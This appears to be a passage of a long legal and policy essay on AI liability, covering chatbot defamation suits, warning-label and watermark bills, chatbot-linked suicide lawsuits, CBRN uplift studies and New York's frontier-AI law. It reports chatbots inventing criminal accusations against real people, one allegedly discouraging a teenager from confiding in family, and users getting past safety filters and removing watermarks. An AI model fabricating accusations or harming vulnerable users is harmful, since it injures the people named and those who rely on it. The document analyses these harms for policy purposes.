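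A complaint from the victim makes fault easier to prove. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter. Still, the letters may be weak evidence of fault for each statement. A newspaper that learns a story is false can stop printing it, but a model may produce a different accusation every time, and knowing that one is false doesn't mean knowing that the next one will be. Starbuck's best evidence may therefore be that Google's AI repeated an accusation, placing him at the January 2021 US Capitol riot on four separate days after the letters.

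James Keene, whose work as an undercover informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges the same kind of repetition. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case against Google proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his amended complaint from October, which alleges that AI Overviews kept making false claims, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after Google was told they were wrong.

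Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule that required this, but how to fix it is a reasonable question. One way is to block a name entirely. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT refused to write several names, including that of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim about a bribery conviction. Such a block stops the libel, but it also makes the chatbot useless for anyone who wants accurate information about that person or someone else with the same name.

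#### What it cost

Walters's case also failed because he admitted he had suffered no damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of damage. It says that a Google AI Overview reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the report was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

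The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case against Google as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost contracts. Google applied to move the case to federal court 87 days after receiving the complaint, but the deadline was 30 days. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

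| Case | What the AI reported | Evidence of fault | Damage claimed | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Embezzlement | None that OpenAI knew the answer was probably false | None | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | A state lawsuit over sales practices | Sources that did not support the claim | $24.7 million for 2024 | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
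| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assault and other crimes | Letters to Google before the statements | Emotional distress and harm to reputation | Google's motion to dismiss failed in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Murder and a life sentence | Repetition after complaints | Harm presumed from the nature of the accusation | Amended complaint in October 2026 |

### Whether the immunity for online hosts applies

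Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a customer posts a false review of a roofer, the roofer can sue the customer but not the website. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes the long debate over whether platforms that choose what each user sees should still have that protection. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because the model writes the sentences.

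The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a post that Spill republished, concludes that Section 230 protects Google's search results but not its AI's answers. Volokh repeated the point in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Baughman agrees in *Defamation by chatbot*, but is Starbuck's lawyer and so has a stake in the answer. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss the case, and it accepted for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. Its lawyers may be saving the argument for later, but it could have ended the case at once, so leaving it out was odd if they thought it strong.

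Whether Section 230 protects an AI developer probably depends on the output. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page word for word and names the source, someone else provided the information. By Wolf River's account, no one else provided the information in its case. The hardest cases fall between these two. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes what Volokh counts as the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries exaggerated the allegations in real documents. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible even "in part" for developing the content, so a developer might be immune for the allegations it passed on but liable for what its model added.

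### New York's warning bill

New York's legislature tried to deal with false statements by requiring a warning. The bill grew out of an experience two legislators had. In April 2024 a reader sent the magazine City & State a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot described a fictitious sexual-harassment case against a state lawmaker. Reporters then entered the names of more than a dozen lawmakers together with the words "sexual harassment". City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them. The chatbot also criticized a real official for failing to act against a senator who did not exist.

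The answers from Meta's chatbot depended on how the request was worded. When asked directly whether a lawmaker had been accused of harassment, it often answered correctly that it could find nothing. The free version of ChatGPT invented no allegations when the reporters gave it the same prompts. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, wrote to Meta the next day to demand answers, according to City & State (2024).

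Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, two of the lawmakers whom Meta's chatbot had accused, led the legislature's work on technology. They introduced a bill that the legislature passed on 9 March 2026. The final text, New York Legislature's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), bill A3411-B, would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative system to display a clear notice that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice.

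The legislature had already softened the bill before passing it. LexBlog (2026) reports that the original version set the penalty at $25,000 and required a warning that outputs might also be "inappropriate". CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, quoted that older wording when it requested a veto, months after the legislature had removed it. The group's complaint that the bill left too much undefined was still fair, since the final text did not define what counts as a conspicuous notice.

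Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. Besides the free-speech concern about artistic content, she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The American Fintech Council, which represents financial-technology companies, had made much the same objection, that the bill treated general chatbots the same as tools built for one limited purpose. Campbell reports that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on the bill. Their interest is easy to understand, because a notice that content may be inaccurate would make little sense for fiction, such as a depiction of a dragon.

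Hochul's objection is sound but would not be hard to meet. A new version could cover only services that answer factual questions and leave out tools for fiction, games and visual effects. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise next year.

A better-drafted notice might still do little for people in the lawmakers' position. Meta told City & State in 2024 that its chatbot already warned users that answers could be inaccurate, but the chatbot still invented the allegations. A notice might even have made it harder for victims to sue, since the Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favor. A better notice would have made the most difference for services like Grok, which puts its warning in the terms of service, where few people will read it.

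### When a conversation harms the user

Hochul has been more willing to sign laws about children. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys containing AI chatbots, according to Willard and Campbell (2026) in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*. Lewis (2026) reports in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* that another 2026 law limits the chatbot features companies may offer to children. Since November 2025, New York has also required AI companion operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

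These laws followed several deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Her central claims were defective design and failure to warn. Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

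Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech and that strict liability did not apply to its app because an app is a service. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

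The distinction is useful but will be difficult to apply. An age check is clearly part of the design. A chatbot's habit of telling a lonely teenager that it loves him also results from design, since the company trained the model to behave that way, but it consists of words. No higher court will review Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several others.

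Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They too claim defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life, and that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to release the model sooner. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

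ChatGPT is a harder case than Character.AI because it is a general assistant. Character.AI sells long, emotional conversations, so its makers had good reason to expect that users would become attached to its characters. OpenAI could argue that, like the telephone companies in Wang and colleagues' comparison, it can't foresee what each user will do. But telephone companies don't read conversations, while the Raines say OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm and never ended a conversation. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

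#### The new European rules

The European Union has settled by statute one of the questions that Conway had to decide. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

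The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognized damage to mental health, and damage to property and personal data files. It also makes cases easier to prove. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. A family in the Raines' position would benefit from both rules.

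The directive won't help the roofer, because harm to reputation is not on the list. It also leaves some doubt about chatbots' advice, since its preamble says that information is not a product and gives the contents of e-books as an example. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer whose chatbot gave the same tip would cite that case. The claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries the columnist's words, while the chatbot's software produced the advice, and that the directive now covers faulty software. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

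### New Mexico's plan for marking imitations

An imitation can hurt someone who has never used the model and has no contract with its developer. In 2026 New Mexico Representative Linda Serrato proposed to address this mainly by requiring marks of origin on AI-generated content. Her bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026), or HB 141, failed, as did the state's other recent AI bills, but it sets out the approach in detail. Much of it resembles California's AI Transparency Act of 2024.

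HB 141 first covers companies that generate content through public services with more than two million monthly users in the United States. These companies must let users add a visible mark, such as a caption saying that AI made the picture. They must also include a hidden mark that records the company, the system and its version, the time of creation, and an identifying number for the file.

The company must also provide a free tool that lets anyone upload a file, or enter its web address, and read the mark. The tool may show which system produced the file but not who used it. If the company licenses its model to another business, the contract must require that business to keep adding the marks, and the company must cancel the license within 96 hours of discovering a serious failure to do so.

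From 2028, new cameras and phones would by default add a hidden mark showing the manufacturer, the model and the time of capture, though owners could turn it off. The mark would help a photographer show that a picture is genuine, but a missing mark would prove nothing.

Finally, HB 141 requires large social networks, messaging services, file-sharing sites and search engines to look for marks in the content they distribute, show users what the marks contain, and leave them in place. They must also give people a way to request the removal of "deceptive synthetic content", meaning realistic AI content, spread without the consent of the person shown, that a reasonable viewer would believe and that shows an identifiable person doing something they did not do. Platforms have 72 hours to respond, but the bill does not say that they must remove the content.

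#### Penalties that add up quickly

The attorney general could collect $15,000 per violation for each day it continued, so a company that left one violation uncorrected for a year would owe about $5.5 million. Anyone who spread deceptive content would be liable to the victim if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was likely to harass, defame, extort or otherwise harm someone. The victim could recover actual damages or $1,000 per view, whichever was greater. A teenager found liable for a fake video of a teacher that got 50,000 views would owe the teacher at least $50 million, though a court would surely look for a way to reduce that amount.

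HB 141 would also have added a year in prison for anyone who used generative AI to help commit a felony other than a capital one. The added year was not limited to imitations, so an embezzler who used a chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet would apparently have received the same extra year as one who cloned the business owner's voice.

Serrato's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Synthetic Content Accountability Act* (New Mexico Legislature, 2025), or HB 401, was stricter in most respects. It covered every maker of a generative system, whatever its size, and would have banned tools designed to remove watermarks. Outside experts would have had to test each system before release and every year afterward to see whether people could remove its marks or add them falsely to genuine content. Platforms would have had to verify the identity of anyone who posted realistic synthetic content, and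 to repeat the check if more than an hour had passed. Serrato was right to drop the identity checks, which would have made platforms collect identity documents or similar data from many harmless users, while a determined deceiver could have posted elsewhere.

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers much less but is in force. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including forgeries, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

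| | HB 401 (2025, not enacted) | HB 141 (2026, not enacted) | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Synthetic images, video and audio | Mainly the same | Intimate images and video, real or forged |
| Hidden marks | All makers of generative systems | Services with over 2 million monthly US users | None |
| Platforms | Label every upload; verify some users' identity | Show and keep marks; respond to requests in 72 hours | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request |
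| Payment to victims | $10,000 or actual damages | $1,000 per view or actual damages | Mandatory restitution if the offender is convicted |
| Criminal penalty | Felony for harmful imitations | One extra year for felonies committed with generative AI | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor |

Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul's January budget proposal would have required AI companies to tag their content and large platforms to keep the tags.

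### A file without its marks

Suppose a former employee uses a popular AI service to make a video of a restaurant owner in Santa Fe insulting customers. The service adds its hidden mark, as HB 141 requires. The former employee plays the video on a screen, films it with an old phone and posts the recording.

Whether a mark survives when someone records the screen depends on its type. Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the same file, so the new recording does not capture it. A watermark slightly changes the picture or sound itself, so it can survive copying and compression, though perhaps not a bad recording. HB 141 requires a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Metadata alone could hardly meet that standard, since free software deletes it in seconds. The bill requires visible marks to be permanent only as far as is technically feasible. It makes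 no such allowance for hidden marks, although nobody knows how to make them permanent.

The evidence on both types is discouraging. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its metadata intact to eight large platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that it was not real, and only in the video's description, where few people would look. HB 141's duty to show and keep the marks addresses this failure. Watermarks survive ordinary copying better than metadata does, but they don't hold up well against people who set out to remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks from a set of images with almost no loss of quality. The winners were specialists, and the former employee probably isn't one, so watermarks would still catch many careless people.

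People can avoid a watermark by running a downloaded model on their own computer. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark that users could turn off by deleting a line of code. HB 141 would not have applied to these users because it regulates only public services.

If the mark is gone, the detection tool finds nothing, just as it would for a genuine video from an old camera. HB 141's platform duties don't help, because the platform has no mark to show. HB 401 would have required the platform to label the video as of unknown provenance and estimate whether AI made it, stating the approximate error rate. Even with a low error rate, most of the videos flagged as synthetic could be genuine. Suppose 10,000 of a million unmarked videos are synthetic, and the platform's software judges 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 synthetic videos and 49,500 genuine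 ones, so only about one flagged video in six would be synthetic.

The restaurant owner could still ask the platform to remove the video, or sue the former employee. Neither step legally requires a mark, but both require proof that the owner did not say those things and that generative AI produced the video. A witness who was with the owner at the time might prove the first, but proving the second could require an expert. If the former employee had made the video with ordinary editing software, HB 141 would not cover it, and the owner would have to rely on defamation law, which does not depend on how the video was made.

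The Take It Down Act's removal rule covers both genuine and forged intimate images, so neither the victim nor the platform has to work out where an image came from. New Mexico could likewise cover any realistic fake, however it was made, but it would still need to require proof of falsity. Otherwise, a politician could have a genuine recording taken down simply because they disliked it. Platforms would need people who can weigh the evidence of falsity, and probably more than 48 hours to do so.

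## Models that can give dangerous technical help

A general-purpose model with broad scientific knowledge can explain to a student why an experiment failed, and it may be able to give the same help to someone who wants to poison people. The loan model in the earlier example can't give this help because it only returns a probability of default.

A narrow system can also be dangerous if its one task is dangerous. Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model built to steer drug designers away from toxic molecules could be changed to propose them instead. But the developers of such a system know that it deals with toxic molecules and can limit who uses it. A chatbot's developer can't restrict access as easily, because it has millions of customers and nearly all of them are asking about something else.

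### What New York counts as a catastrophic risk

S8828's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers a large frontier developer must assess and describe in its published framework. S8828 does not prohibit models from answering particular questions. The weapons clause in the New York State Senate text applies when a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. There must also be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

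S8828 does not define "expert-level assistance". The phrase could describe the quality of an answer. An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), evaluates whether a model's instructions match those of a teacher with a PhD who is used to explaining technical subjects to non-experts. By that standard, a good textbook also gives expert-level help. The phrase could instead mean doing what a hired expert would do, such as working out what went wrong and suggesting what to try next. "Assistance" fits this second meaning better, but a cautious developer would test for both.

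The clause covers only four kinds of weapon, and conventional explosives are not among them. A model that helped someone build a bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 would therefore fall outside the clause, even if it gave expert help.

"Materially contribute" raises the question of what the model added. Researchers call this uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do with other available sources. Suppose a model's help raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and a state weapons program's chance from 60% to 66%. The lone attacker has the larger relative increase, a tripling compared with a rise of one tenth, but the state has the larger absolute increase, 6 percentage points compared with 0.2. S8828 does not specify which measure counts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of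 the research, recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users, because a small improvement may matter more for a state with specialists and advanced equipment.

The $1 billion alternative matters most for radiological weapons, because a device that spreads radioactive material might kill few people but make part of a city unusable for years.

### Information that is already public

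The definition excludes any information in a model's output that the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form, as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia's account of nerve agents therefore creates no catastrophic risk under S8828. But if a plan depends on forty facts from forty journal articles, a model's ordered explanation of them may not be public, even though each fact is. An answer about why one person's experiment failed may have no public equivalent. The exclusion therefore protects developers least where their models are most useful, which seems right.

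A developer can't rely on the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, because the other source must not be a foundation model. The developer could still argue that its own model does not "materially contribute" if an equally capable one is already available. The AI company Reflection made such a comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

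If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the help available to an attacker can grow steadily without any single release appearing to add much. Comparing each model with books and ordinary web searches avoids this problem. But that baseline may also shift, because people post models' answers online and S8828 does not make clear whether a forum carrying such an answer is a source "other than a foundation model".

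### What controlled studies have found

The largest effects come from studies done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, some with AI models and the internet, others with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants did not get the most out of the models, which often did better alone. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the developers' safeguards.

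Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the misuse filters off. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five tasks modeled on producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

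But this result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

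The models in the trial are also more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzed the participants' conversations. It found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, therefore held the novices back, and a repeat of the trial with current models might well have a different result.

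Gupta and colleagues tested planning rather than laboratory skill. Some participants planned a hypothetical attack with a model from the start, some used only public tools, and some started with public tools and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Model-assisted plans sometimes received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can evidently give expert-level instructions without making much difference to the result, so New York was right to require both.

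### What developers conclude

Developers mostly say they can't rule out that their models could give dangerous help, and they add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 partly because its own trials had shown notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, as Zhang and colleagues note. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Amazon used its test results to decide on safeguards before release, so the results describe the model it tested, not the one customers received.

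Some newer tests focus more on what a model can do itself than on novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether its model could predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out alone. These tests matter because a model that can run laboratory equipment might make up for some of the manual skill that the 2025 novices lacked.

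### What older law assumes about expertise

Weapons law is much older than AI, and most of it controls something other than answers to questions.

| Area | What the law controls | What it assumes about expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials | Who may hold listed pathogens, toxins and nuclear material | Knowledge is of little use without the material |
| Laboratories | Containment, security and staff training | Skilled people work in institutions that officials can inspect |
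| Nuclear weapon design | Disclosure of "Restricted Data", whoever produced it | Few people can work out a design for themselves |
| Exports | Goods and unpublished technology sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals | Know-how passes between identifiable people and companies |
| Weapons instruction | Teaching by someone who intends or knows that it will serve a violent federal crime | A teacher can know what the pupil wants |

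The instruction offense is hard to apply to chatbots because the developer seldom knows what a particular user is planning. Export law generally exempts published technology on the assumption that a determined reader could find it anyway, so it doesn't account for how much easier a model makes the search.

Nuclear secrecy law comes closest to controlling knowledge itself. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons from the moment they exist, even if a private person worked them out. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The article's author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether such an order was constitutional. A model that assembled restricted data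 from public sources would raise the same question, but officials might never find out about it.

### The risk chain

Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the series of steps between an intention and a disaster, which they call a risk chain. For a biological weapon, someone forms a harmful intention and an idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and releases it. At each step the person may lack knowledge, money, or access to materials and equipment. Wang and colleagues want regulators to identify these obstacles, work out which ones existing laws depend on, and ask whether AI weakens those.

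AI could weaken the barriers to making a weapon by merging the early steps of reading, forming hypotheses and designing experiments into one, and by saving time and money throughout. More seriously, it could find ways to make a weapon from ingredients that aren't legally controlled, which would get around the laws on materials.

Wang and colleagues argue that rules controlling access to materials and equipment probably still work even if AI spreads biological knowledge, because an attacker would still need both. Rules that depend on keeping methods out of journals are less likely to work, because a model may supply the methods an editor removed.

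The argument is plausible, but the laboratory trial does little to support it. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so the trial tested skill, not access to equipment and materials. Skill may also be a weaker obstacle than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

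If they are right, preventing misuse has to depend more on controlling materials. Since 2010, the federal government has advised companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A strict screening rule would work whichever model the customer had used, including one downloaded from abroad, which New York's law can hardly influence.

### Who may know about a weakness in encryption

In 2026, AI companies also had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge that their own models had helped to produce. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they will not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards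 designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency and two other federal offices had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The dispute is about whether the cryptography research should continue. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and then limit it to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) also reports a request to pause, but writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since said that it isn't slowing AI (ABC15, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

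New York's definition would probably not cover these discoveries, even though broken encryption could cost far more than $1 billion. The weapons clause does not mention cryptography, and the clause on cyberattacks requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so neither is likely to cover a model that finds a mathematical flaw at a researcher's request. The federal government also has little power to keep such discoveries secret. It can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and mathematics is not automatically restricted when it is created, as nuclear data are. This may be why the government reportedly asked for a pause instead of ordering one.

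VandeHei likens the NSA's reviews of unreleased AI models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. But if the account is accurate, federal officials already exercise a power over releases that New York's legislature removed from its own law, and the public doesn't know what standards they apply.

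Part of the case for a pause is the fear among some intelligence officials, reported by VandeHei, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

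Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most weapons knowledge because the threatened systems, unlike the human immune system, can be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, and delaying publication gives other organizations time to do the same. The delay helps only if those organizations know they need to act, and attackers may also learn where to look from a warning specific enough to act on.

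Anthropic handled a separate discovery more openly. In November it privately gave several cryptographers its findings on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer standards. The independent Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the work and found no practical break in the standards in use (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When*). Anthropic published the findings on 30 November.

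A similar group could examine the secret findings under a duty of confidentiality. Those now deciding who may see the findings have interests of their own. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want some weaknesses to stay secret, and the companies are judging the risks of their own research. In their joint statement, the companies mention close consultation with the government but no review by outside cryptographers.

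## The expertise and stakeholders that oversight needs

Wang and colleagues argue that overseeing general-purpose AI takes broader knowledge than overseeing task-specific AI did, because each new legal question has its own experts, terminology and tolerance for risk. A cryptographer can judge how serious a flaw in encryption is, but has no special ability to decide whether a chatbot defamed someone or copied a novel. To a biosecurity officer, a "release" is a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, while to a developer it is a product launch. Weapons control relies on acting before the evidence is certain, but copyright lawyers can usually wait because a court can award money afterward.

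### Skill, knowledge and stake

An official who has to oversee AI may need four different things from other people:

- technical skill, which is the ability to find out what an AI system did, for example by reading server logs or testing a model;
- knowledge of a legal field, such as trade secrets or defamation;
- knowledge of a subject outside both AI and law, such as virology or book publishing; and
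- a stake in the outcome, which means that the person stands to gain or lose from it.

Suppose a novelist complains that a model has copied their book. An engineer can establish that the model reproduces 400 words of it, and a copyright lawyer can judge whether that is enough to matter legally. A publisher can estimate whether readers would accept the output in place of the book. The novelist is the person directly affected, and may also know facts that the others don't, such as which licenses they have signed.

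The same person can have both technical expertise and a stake in the outcome. The developer's own engineers usually know the model best, but they also have a stake in the answer, so their evidence is valuable but someone else should check it. Having a stake doesn't give someone technical expertise. For example, an actor whose voice has been cloned may be the best person to explain the harm but know nothing about watermarks.

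Technical skill can't settle every question that looks technical, such as which measure of bias the law should use. According to Hilla, Sandia National Laboratories told New Mexico's legislature that measures of bias are inconsistent and sometimes conflict. Suppose 60% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40% in another. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those people and make no mistakes in either group, but its impact ratio, the measure New York City uses for hiring tools, would be only 0.67.

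### Who can read the evidence

| Question | Evidence needed | Who can read it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Server logs, access records, copies found elsewhere | Security engineers, trade-secret lawyers | The developer, and anyone the thief might harm with the model |
| Dataset disclosure | Crawl records, licenses, the data | Data engineers, contract and privacy lawyers | Authors, people described in the data, customers, rival developers |
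| Copyright | Training files, extraction tests, sales figures | Machine-learning researchers, copyright lawyers, publishers or economists | Authors, publishers, developers, readers |
| Defamation | The answer, records of who saw it, earlier complaints | Judges and juries for most of it, engineers on whether a fix was possible | The person accused, and users who rely on the answer |
| Imitation | The file, any marks of origin, witnesses | Forensic analysts, and people who know the person shown | The person imitated, audiences, platforms |
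| Dangerous help | Model answers, uplift trials, comparable public sources | Virologists, chemists or nuclear specialists, together with people who design trials | Potentially anyone |

Defamation requires the least specialist expertise, since a judge can compare the accusation with the facts. Assessing whether an AI gives dangerous assistance requires the most. A computer scientist may not notice that a confident answer about growing a virus is wrong, and a virologist who would notice might not realize that a trial had too few participants to detect a real effect.

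Those affected also differ in how well they can organize. A developer whose model weights are stolen is a single company with lawyers. Authors have associations, though many authors don't belong to one. The future victims of a biological weapon don't know they will be victims, so officials have to consider their interests without hearing from them.

### New York's new offices

New York has made a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in its Department of Financial Services, responsible for the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul intends DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws more generally, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The department has some relevant experience because it already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so some of its staff are used to reading reports of security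 breaches.

Those staff started the work on the RAISE Act with the state's information-technology office and its homeland security division, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). DIGIT made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

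That experience suits the RAISE Act, which is largely about whether companies publish certain documents and keep the commitments in them. Judging whether a company designed its virology tests well requires different expertise. More full-time staff were due to join DIGIT in the following weeks and months, but WRFA's account does not give their number or fields.

#### Registration and fees

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From that date, the New York State Senate text bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs.

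The disclosure statement mostly describes the company rather than its models. It lists the company's trading names, its offices in New York, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more, and most have no such owner. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important information changes.

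After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct a false one. A year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the attorney general can seek much larger penalties.

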